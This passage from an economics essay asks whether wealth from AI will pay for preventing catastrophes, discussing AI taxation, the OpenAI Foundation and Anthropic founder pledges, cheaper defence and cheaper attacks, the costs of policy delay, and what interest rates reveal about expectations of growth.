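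Norway did much better. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and has built a fund worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Some of the country's wealth has gone to preventing catastrophes. Norway helped found CEPI, the coalition that funds epidemic vaccines, and is one of its larger donors. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found its oil in 1969.

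AI income may be harder to tax than oil income because an AI company can book its profits in another country or move its computers there, whereas an oil field can't be moved. AI could also weaken citizens in a way that oil did not. If companies and governments no longer needed most people's work, strikes would put little pressure on them.

### Gifts from AI fortunes

Philanthropy is the most direct test of whether AI wealth reaches prevention, because a rich donor can act without persuading voters or a parliament. The largest pool of money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The next table compares the foundation's grants and promises with that figure.

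| | Amount | Share of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| All grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| AI resilience grants nearing completion in spring 2026 | over $130 million | 0.08% |
| Health data grants, September 2026 | over $125 million | 0.07% |
| Grants to community groups, October 2026 | $50 million | 0.03% |
| Planned for the year from March 2026 | at least $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Long-term commitment | $25 billion | 15% |

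Only part of this money is for preventing catastrophes. The $25 billion covers both AI resilience and curing diseases, and the $1 billion announced in Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* covers those two purposes plus jobs and community programmes. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* defines AI resilience to include cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, protection from engineered pandemics, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba promised to publish the first grants soon. At the start of October, that essay was still the latest resilience news on the OpenAI Foundation's front page, although the foundation had by then announced Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) and the community grants in its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

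The resilience grants are tiny compared with the foundation's $167 billion stake, but in its first year the programme may spend more than Ord estimates the whole world spent on reducing existential risk in 2020. The foundation is also new and cannot sell that much stock quickly, so its 2025 grants are a poor guide to what it will give over a decade.

The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest because its money comes from its stake in OpenAI. If a safety rule lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, or 13 times its first round of resilience grants. The foundation also controls OpenAI, so it could do more for safety by delaying a dangerous model than through any grant, but a delay could also cost it far more than a grant would.

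Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of $3.7 billion for each of them, which makes the pledge worth about $21 billion, and possibly twice that at the company's later valuation. Employees have promised shares worth billions more, which the company says it will match. The founders' pledge does not commit them to funding catastrophe prevention. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended philanthropy by praising the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS, for saving tens of millions of lives. If a tenth of the $21 billion went to prevention over ten years, it would provide about $210 million a year, compared with the $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's package for the United States would cost.

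Donors often take years to turn a pledge into grants, and a shareholder who expects AI companies to keep growing has a reason to wait. But money that arrives after a catastrophe cannot help prevent it, so a donor who takes the danger seriously should give sooner than one who funds museums.

The record of Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, suggests that donors' priorities matter more than their wealth. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose fortune is roughly a tenth the size of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. By one count it had given about $340 million to AI safety by 2023, and in 2025 it offered another $40 million for technical research alone. It also became a major funder of work against pandemics several years before Covid-19. Many far richer people have given much less to these causes.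 Moskovitz and Tuna started funding this work because they found arguments about the size of the risks persuasive, at a time when AI companies had made almost nobody rich.

### Cheaper protection and cheaper attacks

AI can also increase safety by making it cheaper. This is a price effect, a change in what people choose because a cost has changed, and it works even if nobody's income rises. Suppose a country has a VSL of $10 million and rejects an inspection programme that costs $18 million per death prevented. If AI takes over half the work at almost no cost, the price falls to about $9 million and the programme becomes worthwhile.

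Price effects avoid several weaknesses of the luxury argument. They do not depend on curvature (γ) or on whether new products keep extra money valuable. They also help when a government counts only part of the benefit. If it pays at most $2 million per death prevented, as in the earlier example, it rejects a vaccine programme that costs $10 million per death prevented but will fund it if AI cuts that cost to $1 million. Growth can also get the programme funded, but only if the programme's cost does not rise along with wages.

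When protection gets cheaper, total spending on it can rise or fall. Suppose the price halves. If people buy four times as much, their spending doubles. If they buy only 41% more, their spending falls by 29%, although they are safer than before. A shrinking share of the budget could therefore be a sign of success, which budget data alone would not show.

AI companies already give some defenders cheaper tools. Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million to Britain's biosecurity laboratory in credits and access to their models, not cash. OpenAI's $1 billion cyberdefence programme offers AI tools, training and technical help to organisations that run essential services in the United States. Credits cost a company less than their list price and may also win it customers, so these figures overstate what the companies give up, but a hospital that could never have afforded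 a security team still gets better protection.

Attackers benefit from lower prices too. Zaremba warns that the AI tools that speed up biological research could also make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. Suppose an engineered pathogen costs $10 million to make, ten hostile groups can afford it, and existing defences stop 90% of attacks. If every group tries, one attack succeeds. Now suppose AI cuts the cost to $1 million, which 200 groups can afford, and helps defences stop 99% of attacks. If every group tries, two attacks succeed, twice as many as before, even though each attack is only a tenth as likely to get through.

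One solution is to lower costs only for defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that gives vetted developers and American government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for work in biology. This helps until attackers get a comparable model from another company or steal one. Defence also takes time and money that AI can't easily reduce. An AI system may design a vaccine in a day, but researchers still need months to test it on people, and factories have to produce billions of doses.

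### When policy lags behind technology

Fast growth usually makes people safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. That result assumes policy keeps up. A simple calculation, which they do not make, shows how much a policy delay could matter.

It uses their simulation values (α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5), holds the value of the future fixed, and starts when safety measures first become worthwhile, with a hazard of 0.1% a year. The government does nothing for L years, during which the hazard grows as fast as technology. It then adopts the best policy at once, and from that point the hazard falls by 0.2% each time technology advances by 1%. If technology grows at a rate g, the total from then on is:

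cumulative risk = 0.001 × (e^(gL) − 1)/g + 0.001 × e^(−0.2gL)/(0.2g)

The first part builds up during the delay and the second during all the years that follow.

| Delay | Cumulative risk at 2% growth | Cumulative risk at 20% growth | Chance of survival at 2% | Chance of survival at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.025 | 78% | 98% |
| 10 years | 0.25 | 0.05 | 78% | 95% |
| 20 years | 0.26 | 0.28 | 77% | 76% |
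| 30 years | 0.26 | 2.0 | 77% | 13% |

At 2% growth, a delay of 30 years hardly matters, because technology less than doubles in that time. At 20% growth, a delay of ten years doubles the risk, but total risk is still a fifth of what it would be with slow growth. Fast growth stops being safer than slow growth when the delay reaches about 19.5 years. After 20 years of fast growth, technology has advanced 55-fold and the hazard has reached 5.5% a year. Another ten years without action would make a catastrophe very likely.

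Real delays are close enough to 20 years to make this a serious concern. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first scientific warning, and NASA was less than halfway to its asteroid-detection target 14 years after Congress set it.

Institutions might speed up as growth does. If a government's response time falls from ten years at 2% growth to one year at 20%, the faster growth cuts cumulative risk to a tenth of its level at 2%, the same reduction as when there is no delay. AI could help officials draft rules, inspect laboratories and spot new dangers. But elections happen on fixed dates, and parliaments may take years to ratify a treaty even if officials draft it quickly.

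In the model, the same technology raises both the hazard and the income that pays for protection. If dangerous AI systems arrive ten years before most of the income from AI, people will still have the budgets and priorities of a poorer society when the danger appears. Even if officials act quickly, protection would then come late, because citizens would not yet be willing to pay for more protection.

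Transition risk, the danger from developing new technology, can also cancel the benefit of fast growth. If, as before, the yearly transition risk rises with the square of the pace of development, and policy does nothing about it, total transition risk is ten times as high at 20% growth as at 2%.

| Transition risk at 2% growth | Total risk at 2% growth | Total risk at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
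| 0.025 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.425 |

These totals assume no delay in policy. Slow growth becomes safer once transition risk at 2% growth exceeds 0.025, only a tenth of the risk from existing technology. Nobody knows whether the real transition risk is higher or lower than that.

### Whether people already expect to be rich

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner becomes more careful as soon as it expects faster growth, before any new income arrives. If people now expected AI to make them rich, the same effect might shorten the delay.

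Interest rates offer a way to check. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, which allow for inflation, should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that money now, so they save less and borrow more. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. In the standard theory:

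real interest rate = rate of impatience + γ × growth + yearly chance of extinction

With a γ of 1.5 and impatience of 2% a year, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 5%, and growth of 10% implies 17%. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds mostly yielded between 1% and 2.5% from 2023 to 2025. The formula overstates interest rates even in ordinary times, so a large rise in rates would be more informative than their level, but no such rise occurred in those years. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates fell on average around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024.

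This is good evidence that investors did not confidently expect explosive growth or extinction within a few years, but they may still have seen a modest chance of either. By the same formula, if investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will jump to 10% immediately and stay there, the ten-year interest rate should rise by only about 0.7 percentage points, because people value a bond mostly for the money it would pay them if they stayed poor. At a 50% chance, the rate should rise by about 4.3 points. New products could also keep rates low if they give people good reasons to save for a richer future.

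The seven AI companies in Furman's count have more than tripled in value, which suggests that investors expect large profits from them. This doesn't necessarily mean faster economic growth, because a few companies can do extremely well in an economy that grows at an ordinary pace. Furman's estimate indicates that shareholders who feel richer have so far raised their ordinary spending, and he warns that the gains could disappear again.

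Even people who were certain that AI would make them rich would be only a little more careful today. Because utility has a ceiling in the earlier example with a γ of 2, unlimited future wealth would raise the value of protecting each future year by at most 20%, and people would still have to pay for that protection out of today's income. The amount they would pay to save a year of life would rise 118-fold only once they were ten times richer.

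A government could act on some of that willingness now by borrowing. If it borrows $100 billion for 20 years at a real rate of 2%, it will owe about $149 billion in today's prices. If the country is ten times richer by then, repaying the debt will take the same share of its income as about $15 billion would today. Low interest rates make this cheap for a government that is more confident about AI than investors are. But if the growth does not come, or the gains go to companies the government cannot tax, ordinary taxpayers will have to repay the full $149 billion.
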